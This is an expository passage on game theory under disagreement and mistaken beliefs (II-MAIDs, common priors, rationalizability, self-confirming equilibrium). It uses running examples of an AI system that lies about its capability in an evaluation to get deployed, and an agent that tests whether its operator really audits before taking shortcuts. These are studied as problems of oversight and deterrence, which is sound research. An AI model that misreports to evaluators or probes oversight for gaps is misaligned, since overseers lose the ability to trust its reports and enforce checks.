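Hypergames and II-MAIDs can both represent disagreement about the structure of the game. Interactive POMDPs, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced in 2005, suit an agent that has to work out over time what kind of agents it is dealing with. In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, one agent acts repeatedly in a world that it sees only in part and updates its beliefs after each observation. The interactive version also gives it beliefs about models of the other agents, and those models can include the other agents' beliefs about its own model. According to Foxabbott and colleagues, interactive POMDPs allow uncertainty about the other agents' types or models, while II-MAIDs also allow uncertainty about the structure of the game.

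Gal and Pfeffer's networks of influence diagrams (2008) are closer in form to II-MAIDs because they also build belief hierarchies out of diagrams. According to Foxabbott and colleagues, these networks assume a common prior over types, but II-MAIDs do not.

A game is also hard to describe when a player has never thought of one of the actions. Theories of games with unawareness, developed by Feinberg, by Halpern and Rêgo, and by Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, address such cases. A player who has never heard of scissors in rock-paper-scissors has no belief about it, not even that its probability is zero. Assigning it probability zero requires having thought of it, and a player who does so can still work out what scissors would beat.

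An II-MAID can imitate unawareness by leaving scissors out of every diagram the player considers possible. This works until the opponent plays scissors. Her policy may still prescribe a reaction, because policies cover situations she has ruled out, but nothing in her beliefs explains it. Bayesian updating can't help either, because it never raises a probability from zero.

### Can a common prior explain the disagreement?

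These frameworks are sometimes unnecessary, because Harsanyi's method can explain the disagreement by giving the players different private information. Suppose the AI system gives the true game a probability of 0.01 instead of zero. We can then model the situation as a lottery that selects the true game with probability 0.01 and the other game with probability 0.99, with only the human learning the result. Both players' beliefs follow from this lottery by conditioning, so the system is not mistaken when the unlikely game is selected.

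In the actual example the system is certain. If a common prior p exists, the probability of each subjective MAID must equal the probability that an agent assigns to it, averaged over the whole list. For the system's belief in $S^H$, this means

$$p(S^H)=P_A^{S^H}(S^H)\,p(S^H)+P_A^{S^A}(S^H)\,p(S^A)=0\cdot p(S^H)+0\cdot p(S^A)=0$$

So the true situation has probability zero, and $S^A$ has probability one. This distribution satisfies the averaging condition for both agents. But conditioning on an event of probability zero is undefined, so the human could not reach her correct belief in $S^H$ by updating from this prior. Foxabbott and colleagues conclude that the example has no common prior.

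Players' beliefs can rule out a common prior even when nobody is certain of anything false. Suppose the human may be testing either honesty or capability, and the AI system may or may not have read about honesty tests in training. A system that has read about them thinks an honesty test is 80% likely, and one that has not read about them thinks it is 20% likely. The odds are 4 and 1/4, which differ by a factor of 16. Under a common prior, the human's odds that the system has read about the tests must also be 16 times higher when she is testing honesty than when she is testing capability. For example, she could think it 80% likely when testing honesty and 20% likely when testing capability. If she instead thinks it 50% likely in both cases, no common prior exists.

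In this example, any three of the four probabilities fix the fourth, so almost every way of choosing them freely is inconsistent. Maschler, Solan and Zamir note that, in general, consistent situations have measure zero among all belief spaces. Hellman and Samet (2012) show in *How common are common priors?* that this depends on who knows what. They call an information structure tight if, roughly, nobody could learn anything more without adding to what is common knowledge. With finitely many states, every set of beliefs on a tight structure has a common prior. The lottery with probability 0.01 is tight because the system could learn only which game it is in, and that would then be common knowledge. Consistent beliefs are rare when the structure is not tight, as with Harsanyi's types once two players have at least two types each.

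The measure-zero result shows that a common prior is a strong assumption, but not that it is false. A set of measure zero can still contain most of the cases that occur. If people form their beliefs by updating on evidence from a shared starting point, those beliefs will be consistent, however rare consistency is among all possible beliefs.

*Approximately Common Priors* (Lipman, 1995) gives the objection more support. It shows that for any model in which the players' priors give positive probability to the same states, and for any finite number N, another model with a common prior has the same beliefs up to level N. In the example with 80% and 20%, a modeller could therefore restore a common prior without changing the first ten levels of beliefs. Results that depend on only finitely many levels do not need the common prior assumption to be literally true. But some equilibria depend on the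 whole hierarchy. The theorem also does not cover the evaluation game, because the system gives zero probability to a state that the human is certain of.

### Should rational agents share a prior?

Even if a modeller can construct a common prior, the players may not have one. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. Persistent and open disagreement is therefore evidence against a common prior. The theorem does not apply directly to the evaluation game, because the system is unaware that the human disagrees with it.

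According to Hanson (2006), Aumann defended common priors in 1998 by arguing that rational agents with the same information should have the same beliefs, so any remaining difference must come from information. *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (Morris, 1995) asked why economists treat probabilities so differently from utilities. Savage's theory of expected utility derives both separately for each decision-maker, and nobody expects two rational people to want the same things just because they know the same facts.

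Gul (1998) raised a more basic problem in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*. If Harsanyi's model is only a way of writing down belief hierarchies, the stage before anyone has private information never took place, so an assumption about beliefs at that stage has no clear meaning. If the stage is meant to be real, Gul argues, the theory is no longer Bayesian, and the common prior is still problematic. The first objection carries over easily to AI systems, because a system's private information includes what it learned in training, and it is hard to say what it would mean for a network to have beliefs before training.

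Bonanno and Nehring (1996) responded by restating versions of the assumption as conditions on the belief hierarchies, with no earlier stage. Their conditions involve the absence of mistaken beliefs. This gives the assumption a clear meaning but rules out the evaluation game, whose central feature is a mistaken belief.

Common priors also have a methodological defence. Hellman describes the worry that once priors may differ, a modeller can explain virtually any outcome. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* disputes this and looks for results that hold when priors differ. The worry is still partly justified in the evaluation game. The system could sensibly report "low" if it thinks the human fears high capability, or "high" if it thinks she wants it. A modeller who infers the system's beliefs only from its report can explain either report. Predicting the report requires separate evidence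 of those beliefs, such as the system's training data or its behaviour in other tests.

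## What should agents with different games in mind be expected to do?

An agent that plays only once gets no feedback, so it has to predict the others by reasoning alone. In the evaluation game, the human sees both the capability and the report, so her best policy is to deploy honest systems and refuse dishonest ones, whatever she expects the AI system to do. Predicting the system's report is harder. The system has four pure policies, and if the human plays her best policy, they give the following average utilities in the true game.

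| The system's policy | System | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 1 | 1 |
| Always report "low" | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Always report "high" | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| Always report the opposite of the truth | −1 | 0 |

The system does not know these numbers, because it has a different game in mind.

### Nash equilibrium under each agent's own beliefs

Foxabbott and colleagues begin by adapting Nash equilibrium to the interim stage, when the agents have formed their beliefs but have not yet acted. A combination of policies π is an equilibrium if, for every agent i and every alternative policy $\hat\pi^i$,

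$$EU_i(\pi^i,\pi^{-i})\ \ge\ EU_i(\hat\pi^i,\pi^{-i})$$

Here $EU_i$ is agent i's expected utility under its actual beliefs. An equilibrium exists if, as before, everything is finite and no agent forgets what it has seen or done.

The problem is the human's policy in $M^A$, the game that only the system believes in. She is certain that she is not in that game, so her behaviour there doesn't affect her expected utility, and any policy there is a best response. Foxabbott and colleagues give an equilibrium in which she deploys honest systems in the true game and decides at random in $M^A$, while the system always reports "low". But the system thinks that $M^A$ is common knowledge, so if it also thinks that she is rational, it has no reason to expect her to decide at random.

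The definition allows even more equilibria than this example shows. If the human decides at random in $M^A$, the system expects 0 from every policy, so honesty and consistent lying are also best responses. If she deploys only after "high" in $M^A$, the system's best response is to always report "high". All four policies in the table therefore belong to some interim Nash equilibrium, so the concept doesn't narrow down what the system will report.

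### Requiring a best response in every game on the list

Bayesian equilibrium already excludes the random human. Foxabbott and colleagues define it for the game trees that correspond to II-MAIDs. It requires the inequality above to hold in every state of the world, not just the actual one. In the state where $M^A$ is correct, the human is certain of $M^A$, so her policy there must be a best response. If the system always reports "low", deploying after "low" is worth 0.4 to her and refusing is worth 0, so she must deploy. The criticism therefore applies to interim Nash equilibrium but not to Bayesian equilibrium.

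Foxabbott and colleagues prove that a Bayesian equilibrium exists under the same conditions. They set the concept aside because they think it belongs to the stage before the players have their beliefs, and II-MAIDs omit that stage.

This is not a strong reason. The definition compares expected utilities using only each agent's beliefs in each state and contains no prior over the states. Kojevnikov and Song (2025), in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors*, prove existence under broad conditions even when the players' beliefs are mutually inconsistent. An II-MAID also lists every agent's beliefs in every entry, so a modeller can impose the condition directly. In general, an agent's policy would have to depend on its beliefs as well as what it sees, as it does in the trees. The evaluation game doesn't need this change, because the human observes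 different things in the two diagrams and the system has the same beliefs in both.

Bayesian equilibrium has two other weaknesses. First, it does not determine which report the system sends. Reports do not directly affect payoffs, so there is an equilibrium of $M^A$ in which every system says "high" and the human deploys after "high". Neither honest reporting nor consistent lying is an equilibrium, for the reason given earlier. Second, in every Bayesian equilibrium the system is certain that the human will deploy it, but its actual average utility can be anywhere from −0.8 to 0.8.

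The other weakness is that each agent has to know the others' policies. The system must correctly predict how the human would act in a game that she is not playing. It is unclear how the system could do this without feedback or earlier rounds.

### Recursive best response

Foxabbott and colleagues propose that each agent should work out its prediction of the others. They limit the belief hierarchy to a finite depth and solve it from the bottom:

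1. At the deepest level, fix the policies of all agents but one. That agent then faces an ordinary decision problem.
2. Solve the problem, starting with the agent's last decision and working back to the first.
3. One level up, replace the agent's beliefs with the policy just found. The agents above can now treat it as part of their environment.
4. Repeat until every agent in the true game has a policy.

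The evaluation game takes three rounds. In the first, the system thinks that the human expects honest reports, so her best response in $M^A$ is to deploy only after "low". In the second, the system best-responds to this policy by always reporting "low", and it expects a utility of 1. In the third, the human in the true game foresees this report, sees the capability herself, and deploys only if the report is honest.

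The system expects 1 but gets 0.8 on average, and the human gets 0.9. The system would have gotten 1 by being honest. The entire shortfall comes from the 10% of cases where capability is high and the human catches the lie, because the system expects 1 in those cases and gets −1.

A solution exists if there are finitely many decisions and levels and the agents are open-minded. An agent is open-minded if, for each situation it could face, it considers at least one diagram containing that situation to be possible. Otherwise it would have no beliefs to act on there. There can be more than one solution, because two actions can tie.

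Foxabbott and colleagues say the method guarantees common knowledge of rationality, but this is only partly true. Each computed policy is a best response to the beliefs at its level, but the lowest-level policy is assumed. They suggest the system may expect the human to assume honesty because she does not model it as a utility maximiser. In that case, the system does not think she considers it rational, so its rationality is not common knowledge.

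### What the bottom level decides

Changing the policy at the bottom can reverse the result. Suppose the system thinks that the human expects a truthful report with probability h, whatever the capability. After a report of "high", she would calculate

$$\Pr(\text{high capability}\mid\text{"high"})=\frac{0.1h}{0.1h+0.9(1-h)}$$

She deploys if this is below 1/6, which happens when h is below 9/14 (about 64%). By the same calculation, she deploys after a "low" report when h is above 5/14 (about 36%).

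| Truthful reports she is thought to expect | She deploys after | The system's best response |
|---|---|---|
| More than 64% | "low" only | Always report "low" |
| Between 36% and 64% | Either report | Any policy |
| Less than 36% | "high" only | Always report "high" |

Recursive best response therefore predicts a single policy only if the assumed report is informative enough. There is another problem if the recursion starts from a policy of always reporting "low", because the human then never expects to hear "high" and Bayes' rule does not determine what she should conclude if she does. The system should still report "low" if she would refuse to deploy after hearing "high", but it is indifferent between the two reports if she would deploy.

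In other games, the number of levels also matters. In the audit game, the regress described earlier makes the agent switch between the shortcut and the full check each time two levels are added. A modeller who knew the starting assumption and the number of levels could still predict the agent's choice exactly.

### Level-k reasoning and mirage equilibrium

Behavioural economists use a similar recursion, called level-k reasoning, to explain how people play unfamiliar games. A level-0 player follows a simple rule, or anchor, such as choosing at random. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. In the related cognitive hierarchy model, each player best-responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. Both models yield a prediction for every level once the anchor is fixed. They also fit many laboratory results that equilibrium analysis misses, such as bidders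 failing to allow for how often the winner of an auction has overestimated the prize.

These models usually assume that the players know the true game and differ only in how far they reason. Recursive best response also allows a different diagram at each level, but it depends on the bottom level just as level-k models depend on the anchor. Liu and Ziegler (2025), in *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning*, quantify this dependence for finite two-player games, assuming little more than that players at each level expect to face someone at a lower level. If the anchor can be anything, the possible predictions are exactly the actions that are best responses to at least one belief about the other player. This is true even at high levels, so extra steps of reasoning don't by themselves rule out any more actions.

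The cognitive hierarchy model helps the human interpret unexpected reports. If she thinks that most systems always report "low" but a few are honest, she can infer that a system reporting "high" is honest and has high capability, so she refuses it. In the level-k model, a human who expects every system to report "low" has no basis for interpreting a "high" report.

Players may also be unsure of each other's anchors. Murayama (2015) found that this uncertainty does not change the prediction in dominance-solvable games, where repeatedly removing inferior actions leaves only one outcome, but the evaluation game is not dominance-solvable.

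An observer cannot tell from a level-2 choice why the player stopped there. She may be unable to reason further, or she may think that her opponent stops after one step. Liu and Ziegler distinguish these explanations and note that experimenters can interpret estimated levels as beliefs about opponents rather than limits on ability. The difference matters for forecasting because a player who only underestimates her opponent will reason further once she learns that the opponent does.

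Mirage equilibrium, which Sákovics introduced in 2001, builds a similar assumption into the beliefs themselves. As Foxabbott and colleagues describe it, each agent thinks its opponents' belief hierarchies are one layer shorter than its own. An agent with three layers of beliefs attributes two layers to its opponent, and thinks the opponent attributes one layer to it. Because this chain must end, one can solve a finite game from the shortest hierarchy upwards, without a common prior. The beliefs in the last layer limit how precise the prediction can be. Unlike in recursive best response, the modeller cannot freely choose how sophisticated each agent thinks the others are.

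### Equilibrium in every player's game

Hypergame theorists have a stricter concept, the hypergame Nash equilibrium, which Trencsenyi and colleagues define as a combination of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium in every player's subjective game. In higher-level hypergames, it must also be an equilibrium in the games that players attribute to each other. In such an equilibrium, no player sees another do something that looks irrational.

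This excludes the pair of policies that recursive best response produces. In the true game, always reporting "low" is not a best response to a human who deploys every honest system, because the system would earn more by being honest. In the system's game, the human cannot see the capability, so her policy does not exist.

The evaluation game has no hypergame Nash equilibrium. For a combination of policies to make sense in both games, the human's decision must depend only on the report. But in the true game she has to deploy the honest systems she meets and refuse the dishonest ones, which she can do from the report alone only if the two types never send the same report. In the system's game, she would then refuse the high-capability system, which would do better by copying the other type. Rock-paper-scissors also has no hypergame Nash equilibrium when one player has never heard of scissors,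 because the only equilibrium of the full game uses scissors a third of the time, and scissors is not in his game.

Hypergame Nash equilibrium is therefore better at describing misunderstandings that nobody would notice than at predicting what happens when agents first meet. *Hypergame Rationalisability* (Trencsenyi, 2025) calls it the strong version and adds a weak one, which only requires each player's action to belong to some equilibrium of that player's own game. A weak equilibrium exists whenever every subjective game has an equilibrium. The weak version allows the system to always report "low" while the human deploys only honest systems, but it also allows the system to always report "high".

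Trencsenyi uses these concepts to work backwards from an observed outcome to beliefs that would explain it. In one example, the prisoner's dilemma, two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. A player who cares only about her own payoff should defect. The program instead lets each player rank the outcomes by one of four attitudes, roughly selfish, altruistic, hostile and cooperative. It finds four subjective games in which mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, and 16 ways to assign those games to the two players.

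Another example is the fall of France in 1940. The French command considered only attacks on the Maginot Line or in the north, and it reinforced the north. Germany attacked through the Ardennes. Since that attack was not in the French game, no strong equilibrium can explain it. The program finds one weak explanation, in which the Germans were sure the French would reinforce the north. Bennett and Dando reached the same conclusion in 1979 by assuming that Germany had intelligence about the French plans.

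How many explanations the program finds, if any, depends on which actions and preferences the modeller lets it vary. The French example has one explanation because the modeller fixed the preferences, while the prisoner's dilemma has 16. Neither result predicts what the players would do next time. The current program also handles only two-player, single-round games with at most two levels of belief.

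### Rationalizability

Rationalizability makes predictions without requiring the agents to know each other's policies. It starts from all policies and removes those that are not a best response to any belief about the other players. It then repeats this step, allowing only beliefs about the policies that remain, until no more can be removed, which in a finite game always leaves each player with at least one policy.

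In the system's version of the evaluation game, this removes only the human's policy of always refusing. That policy is never a best response, because deploying after every report earns her 0.4 whatever the system does. Her three other pure policies each deploy after at least one report, so the system can expect at least a 50% chance of deployment if it picks the report she is more likely to accept. But if it thinks she is equally likely to accept only "low" or only "high", both reports give it the same chance of deployment, so all four reporting policies survive, including honesty.

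Brandenburger and Dekel showed in 1987 that the actions that can occur in an equilibrium with subjective beliefs are exactly the rationalizable ones, provided that players may think their opponents' actions are correlated. In such an equilibrium, each player receives a private signal before acting and best-responds to every signal, but the players may have different priors about how the signals are related.

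The game of Chicken shows how much different priors matter. Suppose each driver privately receives a signal to yield or to go. A driver told to go should obey only if the other is at least 2/3 likely to yield. Under a common prior, each of the two outcomes in which one driver goes and the other yields must therefore be at least twice as likely as a crash, so the probability of a crash can be at most 1/5. Different priors remove this limit, because each driver can be confident that the other will yield even when an outside observer is certain that both will go.

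Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2003), in *Rationalization and Incomplete Information*, extend the procedure to players who do not know each other's payoffs. Their method, Δ-rationalizability, removes pairs of a payoff type and a strategy. The Δ stands for restrictions on the players' beliefs that the modeller states explicitly and treats as common knowledge. One such restriction is that each player considers all of the other's types possible. Some strategy survives for every type if the restrictions concern only payoff types, but restrictions that also concern behaviour may contradict the assumption of rationality, in which case nothing survives.

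In games with one simultaneous move, an outcome is Δ-rationalizable if and only if it can occur in some Bayesian equilibrium that satisfies the restrictions, for some list of types. The choice of list is therefore an assumption too. The two-entry list for the evaluation game rules out honest reporting in equilibrium, but a longer list would allow it, such as one with two versions of the human who have the same payoffs, one expecting honest systems and the other expecting liars. A system that thought the two equally likely would have no reason to prefer either report. *Hierarchies of Belief and Interim Rationalizability* makes the related point that ordinary belief hierarchies can leave out information that affects what players do.

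Δ-rationalizability can still give a sharp prediction. Battigalli and Siniscalchi apply it to a planner who wants to give an object to whichever of two people values it more. One values it at 2 or 3 and the other at 1 or 2. Both know who values it more, but the planner does not. Each person decides whether to take part. If only one does, she gets the object for free. If both do, they pay a small fee and bid in an auction. After five rounds of elimination, the person with the lower value always stays out, so the other gets the object for free. The argument doesn't require a common prior, only that players who are unsure of the other's value consider both values possible.

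A similar restriction would narrow the predictions in the evaluation game. Battigalli and Siniscalchi mention the assumption that employers never treat more education as a sign of lower ability. Here, the equivalent assumption is that the human never treats a report of "low" as a stronger sign of high capability than a report of "high". The overall probability of high capability is 0.1, so she assigns it at most 0.1 after "low" and deploys. Always reporting "low" is then a best response to everything she might do. A report of "high" is equally good only if the system is certain that she would deploy after that as well. Recursive best response gave the same prediction, but the modeller had to specify a policy at the bottom of the hierarchy. Here the modeller only has to know how the system thinks the human interprets the reports.

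## Which mistaken beliefs survive repeated play?

An agent that plays the same game many times can compare its forecasts with what happens, which corrects some mistakes more reliably than others. In the audit game, an agent that wrongly expects few audits takes the shortcut and soon learns that audits are more frequent. But an agent that wrongly expects an audit on every job does the full check each time, so it may never learn that nobody was auditing.

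*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) describes the same asymmetry in economic policy. In its example, a peasant plants corn because the ruler takes one unit of the harvest in peacetime and all four units only in wartime. An economist who looks at the tax records concludes that the ruler should always take four. If the ruler follows this advice, the peasant stops planting, revenue falls to zero, and the mistake becomes obvious. But a ruler who wrongly thinks a good policy would fail never tries it, so no evidence against the belief appears.

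Off-path beliefs are beliefs about what would follow an action the agent never takes. The path is everything that happens with positive probability under the agents' current policies.

### Best response and confirmation

Several equilibrium concepts allow players to hold wrong beliefs about what would happen off the path of play. *Rationalizable partition-confirmed equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Kamada, 2015) traces the idea to Hahn's 1977 conjectural equilibrium, in which firms can misjudge demand at prices they do not charge. Battigalli defined a version for games in 1987. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) gave a broader definition, and Kalai and Lehrer introduced subjective equilibrium for repeated interaction the same year.

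These concepts share two conditions. Let $\mu_i$ be agent i's beliefs about chance and the other agents' policies, and let $o_i$ be what the agent observes when everyone has acted. For every agent i, every alternative policy $\hat\pi^i$ and every possible observation $o_i$,

$$EU_i(\pi^i\mid\mu_i)\ \ge\ EU_i(\hat\pi^i\mid\mu_i)\qquad\text{(best response)}$$

$$\Pr(o_i\mid\pi^i,\mu_i)=\Pr(o_i\mid\pi^i,\pi^{-i})\qquad\text{(confirmation)}$$

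The confirmation condition requires the agent's beliefs to assign the correct probability to everything it observes. The condition applies only to the policy the agent follows, so the agent's beliefs about alternative policies can be wrong. In a Nash equilibrium, those beliefs must also be correct. If all the models available to the agent are wrong, it may be unable to meet the confirmation condition, and a different equilibrium concept is then needed.

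In a subjective equilibrium, $o_i$ is the agent's whole history of observations, and its policy covers the whole interaction, so the agent can plan for how its actions will affect the others later. For self-confirming equilibrium, Fudenberg and Levine instead assume that players do not try to influence their opponents' future behaviour, as when strangers meet once and then move on to new partners.

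Fewer mistaken beliefs can survive when agents observe play more precisely. *When Should Political Scientists Use the Self-Confirming Equilibrium Concept?* (Lupia, Levine and Zharinova, 2010) uses a version of this concept in which each player receives a private signal about the play. The signal may reveal the other players' moves, only the player's own payoff, or nothing.

Suppose that the agent in the audit game learns about an audit only if it took the shortcut. The full check gives it a utility of 0 whether or not the operator audits, so it can't detect an audit from its payoff either. If it thinks that the operator audits every job, it always does the full check. The operator correctly expects this and audits nothing. Both conditions hold, and the operator gets 0 per job instead of the −1 she gets in the Nash equilibrium. If the agent could see her audit decision on every job, it would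 find out on the first job that its belief is wrong. More generally, self-confirming and Nash equilibria coincide in games with one round of simultaneous moves if everyone sees what everyone did, because play reaches every decision and no one can stay wrong about what the others do.

### Two players who both fear a dispute

Fudenberg and Kreps gave the first example of such mistakes leading to an outcome that cannot occur in any Nash equilibrium. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) analyses a three-player version, which one can read as a truce. Player 1 either keeps the peace or starts a dispute, and if he keeps the peace, player 2 has the same choice. If either starts a dispute, player 3 has to rule in favour of one of them without knowing who started it.

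| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody starts a dispute** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Player 3 rules for player 1** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Player 3 rules for player 2** | 0 | 3 | x if player 1 started it, y if player 2 did |

Suppose player 1 is sure that player 3 would rule for player 2, while player 2 is sure that player 3 would rule for player 1. Each expects 0 from a dispute and 1 from peace, so both keep the peace. Player 3 never has to rule, so neither player sees evidence against their belief.

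No Nash equilibrium gives this outcome, because the truce lasts only if players 1 and 2 disagree about how player 3 would rule. Let p be the actual probability that player 3 would rule for player 1. Player 1 keeps the peace only if player 1 believes that 3p ≤ 1, or p ≤ 1/3. Player 2 keeps it only if player 2 believes that 3(1 − p) ≤ 1, or p ≥ 2/3. In a Nash equilibrium both players respond to the actual p, so at least one of them would start a dispute.

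Players 1 and 2 may be able to settle their disagreement by thinking about player 3's interests. Dekel and colleagues define rationalizable self-confirming equilibrium, which also assumes that players use what they know about each other's payoffs to predict decisions that are never reached in play. If x and y are both positive, player 3 always prefers to rule for player 2, who therefore starts a dispute. If both are negative, she always prefers to rule for player 1, who starts one instead. But if x is positive and y is negative, player 3 wants to rule against whoever started the dispute. She cannot see who that was, and players 1 and 2 may each expect to be blamed. The truce can then survive even though everyone knows everyone's payoffs.

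Fudenberg and Kamada show that knowing what others observe can also help a player avoid mistaken beliefs. In their example, player 1 can stay out and get 0, or join and get player 2's payoff from a game of matching pennies against player 3, plus 0.1. In matching pennies, each side wins or loses 1, and neither has an advantage if both play well. If the other two play only when player 1 joins, she may reasonably fear that player 2 has not learned to play well. If they play every round whether or not she joins, and she knows they see each other's moves, she can infer that they have learned. She can then expect to gain 0.1 on average by joining, although she has never watched a round.

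### When a Nash equilibrium has the same play

Kalai and Lehrer showed that in repeated games where agents know their own payoffs and see all actions, every subjective equilibrium produces the same play as some Nash equilibrium. We can construct this Nash equilibrium by keeping everyone's behaviour on the path of play and changing only how agents respond to deviations. If one agent deviates, the others now respond exactly as it expects. Each agent's beliefs about the consequences of deviating are then correct, so it still has no reason to deviate.

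This works because everyone can see who deviated, so the others can respond differently to each deviator. In the truce, player 3 would have to rule for player 2 if player 1 started the dispute and for player 1 if player 2 did, so she would need to know who started it. *Self-confirming equilibrium (SCE)*, a set of lecture slides on the 1993 paper, lists two further requirements in games where everyone can identify a deviator. Each player must justify all her actions with the same beliefs and treat the other players' choices as independent. Kamada's 2010 counterexample shows that a broader version of the theorem needs a stronger consistency condition.

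The theorem concerns behaviour and does not imply that the agents understand each other. Even a Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that nobody would carry out. In another of Dekel and colleagues' games, player 1 can take a safe action that gives both players 2. If he does not, player 2 chooses between giving him 3 and herself 1, and giving both of them 0. In one Nash equilibrium, player 1 takes the safe action, and player 2 would choose 0 for both if he did not. But that choice would give her 0 instead of 1, so a player 1 who knew her payoffs would expect to get 3 by deviating.

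### Hidden actions, unknown rewards and dogmatic beliefs

The construction fails when actions are hidden because making a belief true may require changing what already happens. In the audit game with unseen audits, the operator would have to start auditing every job to make the agent's belief true. Auditing costs her 1 per job, and she has no reason to audit when the agent never takes the shortcut.

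Unknown rewards can also sustain behavior that differs from Nash equilibrium. Suppose company rules fix the audit rate at 20%, so the shortcut is worth 0.2. The agent knows the rate but has never had a shortcut discovered. If it believes that discovery would give it −10 instead of −3, it values the shortcut at 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 and always does the full check. No operator policy can make this belief true, because the mistake concerns the agent's own utility. In the only Nash equilibrium under the fixed rule, the agent always takes the shortcut.

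In 2015, Leike and Hutter studied an extreme case of this problem using AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and maximises expected reward. They gave it a prior that puts most of its weight on environments where any departure from a chosen policy leads to zero reward forever. AIXI then follows that policy as long as its expected reward is not too close to zero, even if much better policies exist.

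Suppose an agent gives probability 0.01 to the true hypothesis, that deviating from its policy is harmless, and 0.99 to a false one, that deviating reduces all future rewards to zero. Both hypotheses predict the same observations for as long as the agent conforms, so Bayes' rule never changes their relative probabilities. If average reward lies between 0 and 1, the agent expects at most 0.01 from deviating. It therefore conforms to any policy that it expects to earn more than 0.01, and never sees the evidence that would correct its belief.

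### Private histories as signals

Agents can also have different information because each has seen a different part of the past. Suppose two agents have learned to use the same server, A or B, and a third agent knows this but not which server they use. The third agent should assign probability 1/2 to both using A and 1/2 to both using B. If it treated their choices as independent, it would wrongly assign probability 1/2 to their using different servers. Fudenberg and Kamada likewise note that repeated play can give some players a common signal that others do not see.

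When every agent has its own partial record, each record works as a private signal. The records come from the same events, so they are correlated, and so are the actions that depend on them, even if the agents no longer communicate. Kalai and Lehrer's 1995 concept of subjective correlated equilibrium covers such cases. Each agent has its own beliefs about how the signals and the others' actions are related. Its action must be a best response under those beliefs after every signal it can receive, and those beliefs must assign the correct probabilities to its signals and later observations.

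Brandenburger and Dekel's private-signal equilibria required only that players best respond to their own beliefs, so they allowed an equilibrium in Chicken where the drivers always crash because each is confident the other will yield. If the drivers met and crashed every day, that confidence would violate the confirmation condition.

### Disagreement that both sides prefer

Untested beliefs can also prevent agents from cooperating. *Disagreement, Information, and Welfare* (Čopič, 2014) describes two people who can either take part in an exchange or stay out. There are two equally likely states, and each favours one of the two people. Neither person sees the state directly. The numbers below are a simplified illustration of the mechanism.

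| Payoff to one person | State favours this person | State favours the other |
|---|---|---|
| **Both trade** | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| **Only this person trades** | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| **Only the other trades** | 0.65 | −0.3 |
| **Neither trades** | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If neither trades, both always get 0.4 and learn nothing about how likely the states are. Suppose each thinks the state favours the other with probability at least 0.8. Trading alone then seems worth at most 0.2 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.4, so neither has a reason to start. Trading together seems worth at most 0.38, but it is actually worth 0.5 to each. Neither trading gives the lowest combined payoff in either state.

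In Čopič's result, as in this example, both people prefer not trading under every belief that can sustain it. Telling each other their beliefs does not help, because each thinks that the other is mistaken about the states and would take more than the whole gain from a switch to trading. Aumann's theorem does not rule out this disagreement, because they have no common prior. If they did trade, they would learn the true probabilities from their payoffs and both would prefer to continue. Čopič therefore suggests that a planner could start the exchange with a subsidy. One of the payoff conditions in the 2014 text conflicts, apparently by mistake, with the claim that both prefer not to trade, but the numbers above satisfy that claim and the remaining conditions.

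### Untested deterrence and the cost of experiments

An overseer can't tell from an AI system's good conduct whether the belief about sanctions behind it is true. Suppose two agents each expect audits on 26% of jobs, which makes the shortcut worth −0.04. One agent's operator does audit 26% of jobs, while the other's audits none. If the agents learn about audits only after taking shortcuts, both do the full check every time and their logs are identical. The difference would appear only after one of them had taken several shortcuts.

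Whether an agent would test its belief depends partly on how much future it has. Suppose it gives probability q to an operator who audits every job and 1 − q to one who audits none. It has N jobs left after the current one, and the operator will not change her policy. A single shortcut reveals which kind of operator she is. If there are no audits, the agent gains 1 now and 1 on each later job, and if there are, it loses 3. The test is worthwhile if

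$$(1-q)(N+1)>3q,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad q<\frac{N+1}{N+4}$$

With no jobs left, the agent takes the shortcut only if q is below 25%. With 96 left, it takes the shortcut if q is below 97%. Patient agents therefore correct many mistakes that impatient ones keep. But if the agent thinks it would lose 1,000,000 instead of 3 by getting caught, a q of about 0.01% is enough to stop it from testing its belief. Testing can also be more beneficial in a group. If many agents share their logs, they all learn from one agent's shortcut, and their mistaken belief may stop deterring all of them at once.

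Laboratory evidence suggests that people often forgo useful experiments. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and both players get nothing if the responder refuses. According to Fudenberg and Levine, proposers lost 3 to 5 times as much by not knowing which offers would be accepted as responders knowingly gave up by refusing. Subjects typically play only about ten rounds, and it takes several to estimate how often people refuse an offer, so experimenting may not have been worth the cost. We can't tell from these losses what the proposers believed.

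Small experiments can also mislead. Fudenberg and Levine describe two countries that each grant monopolies to foreign investors. Occasionally one country refuses, and the investor moves everything to the other, so refusing appears in the records to bring zero benefit. But if both countries refused, the investor would stay in both, and the combined benefit per country would be 4 instead of the usual 3. Similarly, testing a new rule on one AI agent may not predict the effect of applying it to all of them.

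Even patient players leave some beliefs untested. Fudenberg and Levine report that such players learn what follows a single deviation but may stay wrong about play two or more steps off the equilibrium path. For example, an agent that takes a shortcut may learn whether the operator imposes a sanction. But if the operator rarely imposes one, she has little reason to find out how the agent would react to different sanctions.

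For the operator, the agent's experiment is misconduct. She loses 4 from each shortcut she does not catch, and if the agent discovers that there are no audits, it has every reason to keep taking shortcuts. She can avoid this by actually auditing 26% of jobs and letting the agent see the audits even when it has done the full check. Auditing lowers her payoff by 0.26 per job, whereas she loses nothing by relying on the false belief until the agent tests it.

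## What happens when no agent's causal model is correct?

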